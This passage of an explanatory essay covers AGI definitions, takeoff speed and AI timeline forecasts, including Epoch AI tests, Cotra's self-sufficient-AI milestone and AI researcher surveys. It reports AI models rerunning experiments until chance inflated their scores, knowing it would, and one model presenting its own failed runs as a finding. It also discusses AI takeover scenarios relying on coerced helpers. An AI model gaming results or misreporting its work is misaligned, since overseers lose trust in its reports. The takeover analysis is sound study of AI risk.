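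*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether AI models could match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a human-invented training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose two models that had never seen the paper on this method, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, cut them off from the internet, and gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a method. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's brought 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training. At equal training time, and counting only legitimate improvements, it brought 15 percent, which Sol seems to have achieved by copying older methods.

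Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a good score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their results. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training and still failed to match it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar conclusion from two case studies, and observed that the tests AI agents do well on tend to have answers that are easy to check. A mathematical proof is easy to check, but judging a new training method requires well-designed and honestly reported experiments.

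Epoch AI's test doesn't show that AGI has yet to arrive. Most well-educated adults couldn't invent a training method either, so the models' failure to do so doesn't rule out AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, or under any definition that takes the median human as its standard. The failure is evidence against superintelligence, because a system that far exceeds the best humans in most fields should at least match them in AI research. However, the test covered only one method, and developers have since replaced the models tested.

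OpenAI's charter definition is probably the furthest from being met. For *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI staff gave leading models tasks from their own jobs and graded the output by the standards they apply to employees. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. The one exception was making basic charts, which the staff had dropped from the test and Epoch AI now partly automates. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. One research organisation is a small sample of the economy, but its desk work should suit these models better than nursing or plumbing.

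Some critics doubt that laboratory tests could ever show whether a system meets the charter definition of AGI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that whether an AI outperforms a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on patients. Meeting the definition therefore depends on the state of the world as well as the machine, and nobody can check whether a system meets it until the system is in use.

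Chollet's definition is harder to judge. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, tests a system on small interactive games without telling it the rules or the goal. Leading models scored below 1 percent at launch, as The Decoder reported. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, at a cost of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That run used ARC Prize's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games and lets it keep notes. With OpenAI's own harness, Astra scored 99.9 percent. Constantin (2026) credits that score to the harness in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

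Whether a special harness should be allowed depends on what one is testing. Chollet has argued that an AGI should handle any new task without special help, since ordinary people can. But customers use a model and its harness together, and the combined system is what can or can't learn the game. Chollet also claims that any true AGI will be able to solve ARC-AGI-3, but it doesn't follow that a system with a perfect score is an AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, makes the same point and expects the model to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world.

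No scores after GPT-5's seem to be public, so we don't know how the newest models would do on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. As of August 2026, the project's website still listed only the scores of 27 and 57 percent. The zero for storing new memories may be out of date, because Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 were the first models to improve substantially over ten rounds of a board game. Improving over ten rounds of one game is still much less than remembering a colleague's preferences for a year.

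Whether AI has reached DeepMind's "competent" level is also undecided, since that depends on what counts as a wide range of tasks. Mollick (2026), *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, sets the bar at an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer, and judges that it has "almost" been met. Fable 5.2 turned a small keyboard into a game console from one instruction and wrote a business plan that would have impressed Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor, if it had come from a team of MBA students. However, when asked to recreate a famously hard literature course, it first built an accurate but joyless website and didn't notice the problem until Mollick complained.

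*AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, applies the firm's August 2025 criteria, under which the first stage of AGI needs only to work within a specific domain under close supervision. Astra meets this loose definition. Forrester accuses sceptics of raising the requirements for AGI towards superintelligence, and names Marcus, because it considers some of his ten requirements closer to superintelligence. The complaint is fair if a critic adds requirements after a system has met the original ones. But Forrester's own requirements are so weak that Astra could meet them even if the sceptics are right about everything it can't do.

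### Is human-level AI superhuman on arrival?

There is a good argument for treating the arrival of AGI and superintelligence as one event. A trained model is a computer file, so on the day training ends, its developer can start as many copies as the available chips can run. Suppose the model is as good as a human expert, and the developer runs 50,000 copies at ten times human speed. In one year they do as much work as 50,000 experts do in ten. Genewein and colleagues start to speak of superintelligence at about that scale. The group would also combine two of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, speed and collective, even though no single copy is smarter than a person.

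The jaggedness of AI abilities strengthens the argument. If AGI must have no serious weaknesses, the first AGI will appear only when AI has matched humans at the tasks that are hardest for it. By then it will probably far exceed them at mathematics, programming and recalling facts, so an AI that is merely human-level at everything may never exist.

Both versions of the argument need a demanding definition of AGI. If the 50,000 experts were copies of a median adult instead, the developer would have half a million years of ordinary effort, which would be valuable for many purposes but wouldn't produce new physics. If AGI means a system already on sale, with all its weaknesses, then AGI has arrived without superintelligence.

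Copying a model also copies its blind spots. Hong and colleagues report that in one of Epoch AI's work tasks, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A thousand copies might well make the same mistake, and might not catch it by checking one another's work. Fable 5.2 used other AI agents as critics and fact-checkers when it built the literature course. Mollick found no major factual errors in the course, but the critics hadn't objected to its dullness.

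Chips limit the number of copies as well. If the first AGI costs nearly as much to run as the people it could replace, its developer can't afford to run a huge number of expert copies right away. Copies that do AI research also need chips for their experiments. There is therefore a good case for merging the terms if the AGI is cheap, fast and expert-level, with no serious weaknesses. For any other AGI, merging them requires a further argument about how quickly its developers could improve it.

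### AGI as a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AGI marks a turning point. They contrast it with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked once it exploded and changed world politics at once. They argue that no particular level of capability stands out as the threshold for AGI, and that its effects would not be immediate. Past technologies such as electricity took decades to transform the economy because businesses had to reorganise, train workers and invent products that used the technology. A company's announcement of AGI would therefore give nobody else a reason to change plans.

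Narayanan and Kapoor also accuse people who worry about AGI of confusing capability with power. Capability is what a system can do when given a task, while power is what it can change in the world, which depends on the access and autonomy people give it. A system might be able to run a power station but have no access to one. They expect businesses to have strong reasons to keep humans in charge, and want regulation to reinforce those reasons where necessary.

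They doubt that superintelligence would soon follow AGI. AI research may depend on slow interaction with the real world, expensive computing and researchers' willingness to abandon popular ideas, and having machines do some of the thinking doesn't by itself speed up any of these. They acknowledge that they could be wrong and want early warning of AI that improves itself. But they say definitions of AGI don't provide that warning, because a system could meet one while being far from self-improvement, or be close to self-improvement without meeting one.

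OpenAI's "AGI era" announcement of September 2026 supports part of this, since it did not by itself change the company's contract with Microsoft. Todd nevertheless defends human level as a meaningful threshold, because an AI with narrower abilities than ours is a tool that makes workers more productive, while one that can do almost everything we can effectively enlarges the workforce and might speed up economic growth. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that people decide whether a capable system works as a tool or as an independent agent.

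Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow adoption is weakest inside the AI industry. A hospital may take twenty years to reorganise around a new technology, but an AI company can use its own model the day training ends. METR's evidence that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic concerns this case. An abrupt change could therefore begin in a few companies while the rest of the economy adopted AI as slowly as they expect. The milestone to watch for would then be the automation of AI research, which is on Toner's list of replacements for "AGI".

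### AI that could survive without us

Cotra proposes a very different milestone, *self-sufficient AI*. This is a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died tomorrow. The machines would have to repair their buildings, mine quartz for silicon, make chips and find new resources as the old ones ran out. In time they would need science that humans don't have.

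Unlike most definitions of AGI, this one is partly about deployment. Even if AI could run power stations, the AI population isn't self-sufficient while humans still run them. Cotra considers this an advantage. She expects companies that make AI and chips to automate their own operations within a couple of years of being able to, and anyone who expects decades of delay has a real disagreement with her about the future.

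Cotra chose self-sufficiency as the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. An AI that killed every human before it could maintain itself would stop running too, so self-sufficiency has to come before that catastrophe. But she notes that AI might seize control while still relying on people for physical work, so a world without self-sufficient AI isn't necessarily safe.

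In early 2026 she thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee, *Asterisk*), he gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never happening. His median estimate is about fifty years.

Yet Lee and Cotra may not disagree much about how clever AI will be. Lee had said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years, but he has doubts about robots. Human hands are full of touch sensors, and human bodies repair themselves and last for decades, while a robot whose elbow wears out in a week is useless to a mine. He had once written that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to become widespread, and six years later they still hadn't. Cotra suspects that humanoid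 robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, in which case better AI would make existing machines far more useful.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines every employee of the semiconductor industry vanishing, leaving only the machines and textbooks, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on those jobs beforehand, because automating them is profitable, and that more intelligent systems will learn the rest by trial and error.

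The two routes to self-sufficiency she describes also show that it differs from superintelligence. In the first, companies build ever more general-purpose robots until people are no longer needed, which might not require AI far more intelligent than humans. In the second, superintelligence comes first and invents tiny self-replicating machines that make the robots unnecessary. Lee thinks even very intelligent AI might need decades to develop such machines.

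Cotra and Lee also discuss how many people an AI population would need before it became self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions. If that number fell to a few thousand, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could keep a hostile AI running. Lee thinks a society where AI makes the decisions and people follow its instructions through earpieces could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency. But Lee thinks it would need far more than thousands of people, because someone has to be at each mine and each broken cable.

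Cotra and Lee would both revise their forecasts depending on whether humanoid robots become much better, cheaper and easier to repair over the next few years. They would disagree about what it meant if specialised machines took over more and more of the work in chip factories while humanoid robots stayed rare. Cotra would count it as progress towards self-sufficiency, while Lee would take it as a sign that the last 1 percent of the work still needs a person.

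## Does a fast takeoff mean that advanced AI is coming soon?

A fast takeoff does not mean that advanced AI is coming soon. Takeoff speed is how long the rise from AGI to superintelligence takes once it has begun, so a fast takeoff could begin next year or in 2090. Suppose forecaster A expects AGI in 2028 and superintelligence ten years later, in 2038, while forecaster B expects AGI in 2036 and superintelligence one year later, in 2037. A has the shorter timeline to AGI by eight years, but B has the shorter timeline to superintelligence by one year.

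Superintelligence arrives at almost the same time in both forecasts. But in A, people live with AGI for ten years before then, and in B, for only one. Suppose a government needs five years to pass a law on superintelligence and train inspectors. If A is right, the government can study real AGI systems until 2033 and still finish in time. If B is right, it has to start in 2032, four years before anyone has built an AGI.

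### Four separate quantities

Each of these forecasts gives a start date and a duration, but not whether progress would be continuous. If AI became ten times as capable during B's one year, the gain could come from 365 daily improvements of about 0.6 percent each, or from a single discovery made in an afternoon. Progress over A's decade could likewise be steady, or there could be none for nine years and then a sudden jump.

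The speed of real-world effects is a fourth quantity. B's superintelligence could exist in a data centre in 2037 while hospitals, farms and building sites went on much as before until the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six endpoints people might have in mind when they talk about timelines: an AI system with particular abilities, an effect on the physical world, AI research that no longer involves humans, the point after which human decisions can't change the outcome, a visible AI takeover, and everyone's death. A forecaster could consistently give a different date for each.

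### What "slow" means

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* classifies takeoffs by how long it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. On this scale, B's one-year takeoff is only moderate.

In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent today, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. Christiano thought that he and his opponents disagreed mostly about the period before powerful AGI. He expected weaker systems to radically transform the world before it arrived, while they expected those systems to matter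 much less.

*A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses simple arithmetic to show that a takeoff can pass this test for slowness and still feel very abrupt. In the version below, people's output starts at 100 and grows by 3 percent a year. AI's output triples every year and is a perfect substitute for theirs.

| Year | People's output | AI's output | Total | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
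| 0 | 100 | 1.4 | 101 | |
| 1 | 103 | 4.2 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 12.5 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 37.5 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 225 | 53% |
| 5 | 116 | 338 | 454 | 102% |

The economy more than doubles in the first four years and then doubles again in the fifth, so Christiano would call this takeoff slow. Yet AI goes from a tenth of all output in year 2 to three quarters in year 5. Threefold annual growth in AI's output is roughly the dividing line between slow and fast takeoffs. If AI's output grew tenfold each year, the economy's first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced about an eighth as much as people did. The economy would have grown by only about a quarter in the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast.

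Christiano described a fast takeoff as growth that jumps from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30. Yudkowsky, who expects a much more sudden change than Christiano does, objected that this was not his view. He expected growth of about 5 percent a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds", with no boom at any point. In that scenario, neither doubling would happen while anyone was alive to measure it, so economic statistics would give no warning.

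Christiano's own forecast is now far more urgent than the word "slow" suggests. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows AI development. The world economy has not doubled in any recent four-year period, so if such a system appeared in 2027 and doubled the economy within a year, the takeoff would be fast by the test Christiano proposed in 2018.

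### The complaint about the word

People who write about AI risk have complained for years that "slow takeoff" sounds like "AI is a long way off", and some admit that they misread it that way themselves for a long time. In fact, a smooth rise may lead to advanced AI sooner than a sudden one. They worry most that officials who are new to the subject may conclude that they have decades to prepare. They suggest using "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter* recommends "gradual" and "sudden" for the same reason.

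Several people who dislike "slow" also dislike the replacements. They reply that "smooth" describes continuity, and that the most important question is how long the world has between the first AI useful enough to transform it and AI that is superhuman at nearly everything. If the first needs 3 × 10^33 operations to train and the second needs 10^34, the path between them could be smooth and still take only a year, because the second needs only about three times as much computing. "Soft" and "gradual" may also suggest that ordinary people will have time to notice what is happening and react. "Long takeoff" and "short takeoff" describe duration correctly, but people would easily confuse them with long and short timelines.

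The most useful reply is that no pair of adjectives can describe takeoff precisely enough. One person calls a takeoff slow if it lasts more than ten years, another if it lasts more than six months. People also disagree about when takeoff starts and ends, and a forecaster can avoid the problem by naming both points and estimating the time between them. One participant cares most about the time between senior officials "waking up" to the prospect of AGI and the first AI systems able to take over the world, because governments would have to take any unprecedented action in that period. That interval depends on politics as well as technology, and neither "smooth" nor "slow" describes it.

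### Why a gradual takeoff could come earlier

The argument that a gradual takeoff brings AGI sooner is that weaker systems are useful. If AI gets better step by step, the systems that precede AGI can do part of the research. They also make money, which attracts investment, and they free workers from other jobs to work on AI. If AI is not much use until some threshold, humans have to do all the research up to that point. The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with a graph in which the "slow" curve is above the "fast" one at every date before they meet.

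Suppose, for example, that AGI requires as much research as today's scientists could do in 30 years without AI's help. If AI doubles the pace of research after a third of the work and doubles it again after two thirds, the three parts take 10, 5 and 2.5 years, and AGI arrives after 17.5 years instead of 30.

This comparison holds the difficulty of AGI fixed, and without that condition the claim "gradual means sooner" is false. Someone who thinks AGI is easy can consistently expect a sudden takeoff next week, and someone who thinks every improvement is hard can consistently expect a gradual one in the 2150s.

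Readers also objected that the argument needs more than the assumption of fixed difficulty. One instead held fixed the date when an AI halfway to AGI arrives. If that date is 2030, a sudden takeoff produces AGI almost immediately, while a gradual one takes several more years, so a gradual takeoff means later AGI. Another reader pointed out that extra investment won't make AGI arrive sooner if AI research already has all the money and talent it can use.

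The halfway comparison seems more relevant now than when the argument first appeared, because forecasters in 2026 can observe how capable current systems are but can only guess how much research is left. If they take today's capabilities as given, learning that the remaining progress toward AGI will be gradual is not by itself a reason to expect AGI sooner.

### Why early and fast tend to go together

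Tom Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff seems at first to support the opposite link between speed and date. It defines takeoff as the period between AI that could readily do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks, weighted by value, and AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess was that the second system needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. He expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year during this period, and perhaps a hundredfold. Closing the gap would take 5.7 years at fivefold growth and two years at hundredfold growth. This calculation doesn't require a discontinuous jump. Astral Codex Ten calls progress of this kind "gradual, continuous, fast, and terrifying" and compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, whose face is also continuous.

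Davidson's central estimate was that training AGI would take 10^36 operations with the algorithms of 2020. He also worked out what would follow if it took only 10^31:

| Chance that takeoff lasts less than | If AGI needs 10^36 operations | If AGI needs 10^31 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| 10 years | 80% | 90% |

The lower requirement also makes takeoff start earlier. In the model, the effective compute behind the largest training runs grows about tenfold a year at first, so cutting the requirement by a factor of 100,000 brings the start forward by about five years at that pace. Takeoff is faster because companies reach the 20 percent mark while they can still increase their spending quickly and take over a larger share of the world's chips. If AGI needs far more compute, they may have used up both options before takeoff begins. If AGI is very hard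 to build, there is also more likely to be a long period when AI does some tasks brilliantly and cannot do others at all.

So in Davidson's model early goes with fast, while in the argument about weaker systems early goes with gradual. The two are compatible because they vary different things, as the invented research example shows when it includes an easier AGI that needs only 12 years of unaided work:

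| | AI gives no help before AGI | AI helps along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Hard AGI (30 years of unaided research) | 30 years | 17.5 years |
| Easy AGI (12 years of unaided research) | 12 years | 7 years |

Help from weaker AI brings the date forward at either level of difficulty, which is the argument for gradual takeoff. When AI helps, making AGI easier brings it sooner and shortens the last third of the work from 2.5 years to one, which is Davidson's result. Easy AGI without help takes 12 years and hard AGI with help takes 17.5, so a person who expects a sudden takeoff can also have the shorter timeline. Most real disagreements involve both difficulty and AI help, because people who disagree about how sudden takeoff will be rarely agree about how hard AGI is.

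In 2023, Davidson's model gave a central date for AGI in the early 2040s. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that, with newer data on computing and algorithms, the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### Measuring takeoff by what it does to the world

In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that a shared forecast for AGI can hide an enormous disagreement. People who worry about extinction and people who don't may both expect AGI within five years, but she suspects that many of those who don't worry expect it to take a very long time to transform the physical world.

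To compare their views, Cotra fixes the start date by supposing that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then asks how many years' worth of progress, at the average pace of the past 20 years, those fields would then make in each calendar year.

On the fast view, AI that automates AI research becomes incomprehensibly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes. It then takes months, weeks or days to create technologies that would have taken humans centuries, such as molecular machines or near-light-speed spacecraft. On the slow view, the feedback loop can't start until machines also do the physical work behind AI, such as making chips. AI improves more gradually and has visible effects before scientists are fully automated, but the world still becomes unrecognisable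 within a few years. On the third view, there is no takeoff. AI makes research somewhat faster, or only makes up for a slowdown that would have happened without it.

Suppose one country's AI is six months ahead of its rival's. If technology advances at its old pace, that lead amounts to six months of progress in weapons. In Cotra's unit, at a hypothetical rate of 20 years of progress per calendar year, the lead amounts to ten years, and at a rate of 400 it amounts to 200 years. Whether the first country to build AGI could impose its will on the others depends far more on that rate than on whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2033.

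The unit combines AI capability with everything else that affects physical technology, including laboratories, factories and permits. Two people could therefore agree about how capable AI will be in 2029 and still give very different rates. Cotra accepts this because she wants to show how takeoff would feel to people outside AI companies. She notes that even the fast view would appear as a quick but smooth climb on a graph of AI's cognitive abilities. Davidson made a similar distinction and expected the economic effects to be slower than the capability gains. He guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them. He thought its actual use would take about ten years to spread from 20 percent of tasks to more than 95 percent, if AI did what people wanted.

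Cotra also warns that timing and speed affect each other in forecasts. People who expect AGI within a year or two often have a mild version of it in mind, so the takeoff they expect looks longer because they measure it from a point further from superintelligence. She fixed the date at 2028 for clarity, but thinks someone who expects a slower takeoff would probably also expect automated science to arrive later.

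### One model, two forecasts

The AI Futures Project's model estimates the arrival of advanced AI separately from the speed of takeoff. It first estimates when the *automated coder* will arrive, an AI that could replace all of a leading company's programmers. It then estimates how long AI will take to become a *superhuman AI researcher*, which makes the company's human researchers obsolete as well, and then to reach superintelligence. These last two stages depend heavily on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the median date for the automated coder in mid-2032. He gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within a year and a 60 percent chance within three years.

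Forecasters can estimate when a takeoff will start without a theory of how it will unfold. For example, the August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project includes a calculation that covers only the time until coding is fully automated. It uses three estimates from Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters. He estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, and he thought that the gain over their unaided speed was doubling every five months and that full automation would correspond to twentyfold speed. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028.

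METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also forecasts dates but not takeoff. It uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model, which it criticises for depending too much on METR's time horizon. One assumption about whether the horizon's growth accelerates could move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. The August update added two other ways of dating the automated coder, one based on the speed-up in coding and the other on company revenue, and all three gave similar dates.

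When advanced AI will arrive and how fast takeoff will be are separate forecasts, so a revision can make the first earlier and the second slower. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update moved dates slightly earlier still. It also accounted for the time needed to train a new model before anyone can benefit from better software, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower.

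The model does link a fast takeoff to the early arrival of advanced AI. In the December version, 17 percent of all simulations had a feedback loop at least as strong as the one in *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario of a very rapid takeoff. Among simulations in which AI mastered coding by 2027, the share was about twice as high, at 35 percent, but that still left about two thirds without such a strong loop. Part of the link comes from the forecasters' assumption that coding ability and research taste tend to improve together. Kokotajlo doubted that the link was real. He reasoned that if AGI comes late, the world will have accumulated so many chips by then that takeoff could be extremely fast.

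Timelines and takeoff speed are linked more simply when forecasters stretch a whole scenario, because this both delays takeoff and makes it longer. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had takeoff last through 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, the 21 months before takeoff become 32 and the 12 months of takeoff become 18, so takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to 75 percent.

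The latest forecasts put advanced AI much sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Even the most aggressive version of their model, from less than three months earlier, put the chance of so large a speed-up from AI by November at under 4 percent.

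Not all of this shift depends on accelerating self-improvement. Lifland and colleagues also extended the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with no further acceleration from automation, and still projected a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. A sceptic therefore can't dismiss that date just by rejecting the intelligence explosion, though the straight line might be wrong for other reasons. Mowshowitz thinks the shorter forecasts are a move in the right direction, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worries that some people are overreacting.

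### Is "soon but slow" the safest path?

Some people who work on AI argue that the safest combination is a short timeline and a slow takeoff. If AGI comes early, there are fewer spare chips for it to exploit, so takeoff should be slower. That gives researchers time to study systems that are dangerous enough to be informative but too weak to take over. This argument sounds contradictory to anyone who thinks "slow takeoff" means "long timeline", because its proponents would seem to want AI to come both soon and late.

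There is a fairly good case for preferring a slow takeoff. *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to go well overall, though it isn't safer in every respect. In a slow takeoff, AI would become important long before it was superhuman, so great economic and social changes would already be under way when the most serious danger arrived. Those changes might alert people to the danger, or leave them too busy to deal with it.

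The case for short timelines is weaker. An early AGI leaves less time for safety research. Both models described above also suggest that early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff, so an early AGI would be less likely to come with a slow takeoff than a fast one. This link isn't decisive, because in the models it comes mostly from facts about AI that nobody can choose, such as how much computing power AGI needs. A company that brings AGI forward by spending more doesn't change those facts. Its spending may use up spare chips, as proponents hope, but it also pays for new chip factories and data centres, which would still be available to speed up the takeoff.

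Uncertainty about dates is another reason not to bet on one combination. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50 percent. Ege Erdil, a researcher whose median date for full automation is 2040, put it at about 20 percent. Both thought that even the lower figure called for a serious plan. Mowshowitz wants plans that would work if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and would not fail if it didn't.

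The distinction also affects when a pause would help. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion. If takeoff lasts a year, it would probably be too late for companies to begin that work after takeoff starts. In forecaster B's world, a two-year pause just before AGI would move AGI to 2038 and superintelligence to 2039. Companies would have two more years to improve their security, but there would still be only one year between AGI and superintelligence, or less if chips piled up during the pause. The same pause just after AGI would also move superintelligence to 2039, but people would have three years with AGI before superintelligence arrived.

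## How much do experts' answers depend on the wording?

Unlike the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who chose their own milestones, people who answer a survey have to use somebody else's, and their forecasts can depend heavily on how the question describes the milestone. When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, their median dates for two descriptions of nearly the same event were 69 years apart.

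### Who answered, and what they read

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results don't seem to be public yet, although AI Impacts' *FAQ* described them as "coming soon" in October 2025. The latest available answers are therefore from October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published them in a journal two years later, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

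The survey's organizers invited everyone they could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2022, and offered $50 for taking part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people with strong views about AI risk had little reason to reply more often than others. About 15 percent of those contacted took part.

The survey software assigned many of the wordings at random. If two large random groups read different questions and give very different answers, the cause is almost certainly the questions, because the groups themselves should be alike. Some respondents got a question about HLMI and others a question about FAOL, with 1,714 and 774 usable answers respectively. In each group, half the people gave the number of years until the milestone had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. The other half gave the chance that it would be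 feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the last figure was 40 years, a mistake in the first survey that the researchers kept so that results would stay comparable.)

Each person supplied three points. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. Their median date for a milestone is the year in which the average curve reaches 50 percent, which may differ from the middle respondent's answer.

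### Sixty-nine years between two definitions

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines working without human help can do "every task better and more cheaply" than people can. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", and an occupation counts as automatable once unaided machines meet the same standard for it. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

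An occupation is a collection of tasks, or one very large task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI), they can do every occupation better and more cheaply too (full automation of labor, or FAOL). FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, but respondents in all three published surveys put FAOL decades later.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
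|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap at 50% | 77 years | 104 years | 69 years |

The gap is much smaller at the 10 percent level, where the 2023 dates are ten years apart. A government that wants to prepare for anything with a one-in-ten chance would plan for either 2027 or 2037.

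*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) finds the same gap in the individual answers, so averaging did not create it. Among people who gave the number of years until a 50 percent chance, the median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among people who gave the probability within 20 years, the median was 30 percent for HLMI and 2 percent for FAOL.

The date of 2116 is much less certain than the existence of a gap. Half of the FAOL group gave probabilities for dates no later than 2073, and their median answer for 2073 was 10 percent. For someone who answered like that, the year the fitted curve reaches 50 percent depends mostly on which type of curve the analyst chose. When Adamczewski reran the original method, the average FAOL curve did not reach 80 percent until 2843. The FAOL answers are also polarised. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster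 of fitted forecasts is near zero and another is near certainty, so a date around 2116 represents few respondents' views.

### Why the dates might differ

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap. They point out that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Perhaps the FAOL group allowed for wars or other disasters that would set research back.

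The probabilities make it hard to believe that this clause is the main explanation. On average, respondents gave HLMI a 35 percent chance within 20 years and FAOL a 12 percent chance. If the clause were the only difference, FAOL's chance would be at least 35 percent multiplied by the chance of avoiding a disruption, so the chance of avoiding one could be no higher than 12 ÷ 35, or about a third. Researchers would have to think there is at least about a two-thirds chance that a disaster derails science within 20 years. Using the median answers of 30 and 2 percent, that chance would be at least 93 percent.

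*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same paper, gives two more explanations that the journal version leaves out. One is that respondents thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". This doesn't fit their other answers very well. The FAOL group also gave dates for four particular jobs, and they expected the AI researcher, who works at a desk, to be harder to automate than the surgeon or the truck driver. When asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics (91 answers) or in the sciences (77). Construction and repair work was not among the top five categories. Respondents may have a high opinion of their own profession, but doubts about robots' physical abilities were not their main reason for giving FAOL a later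 date.

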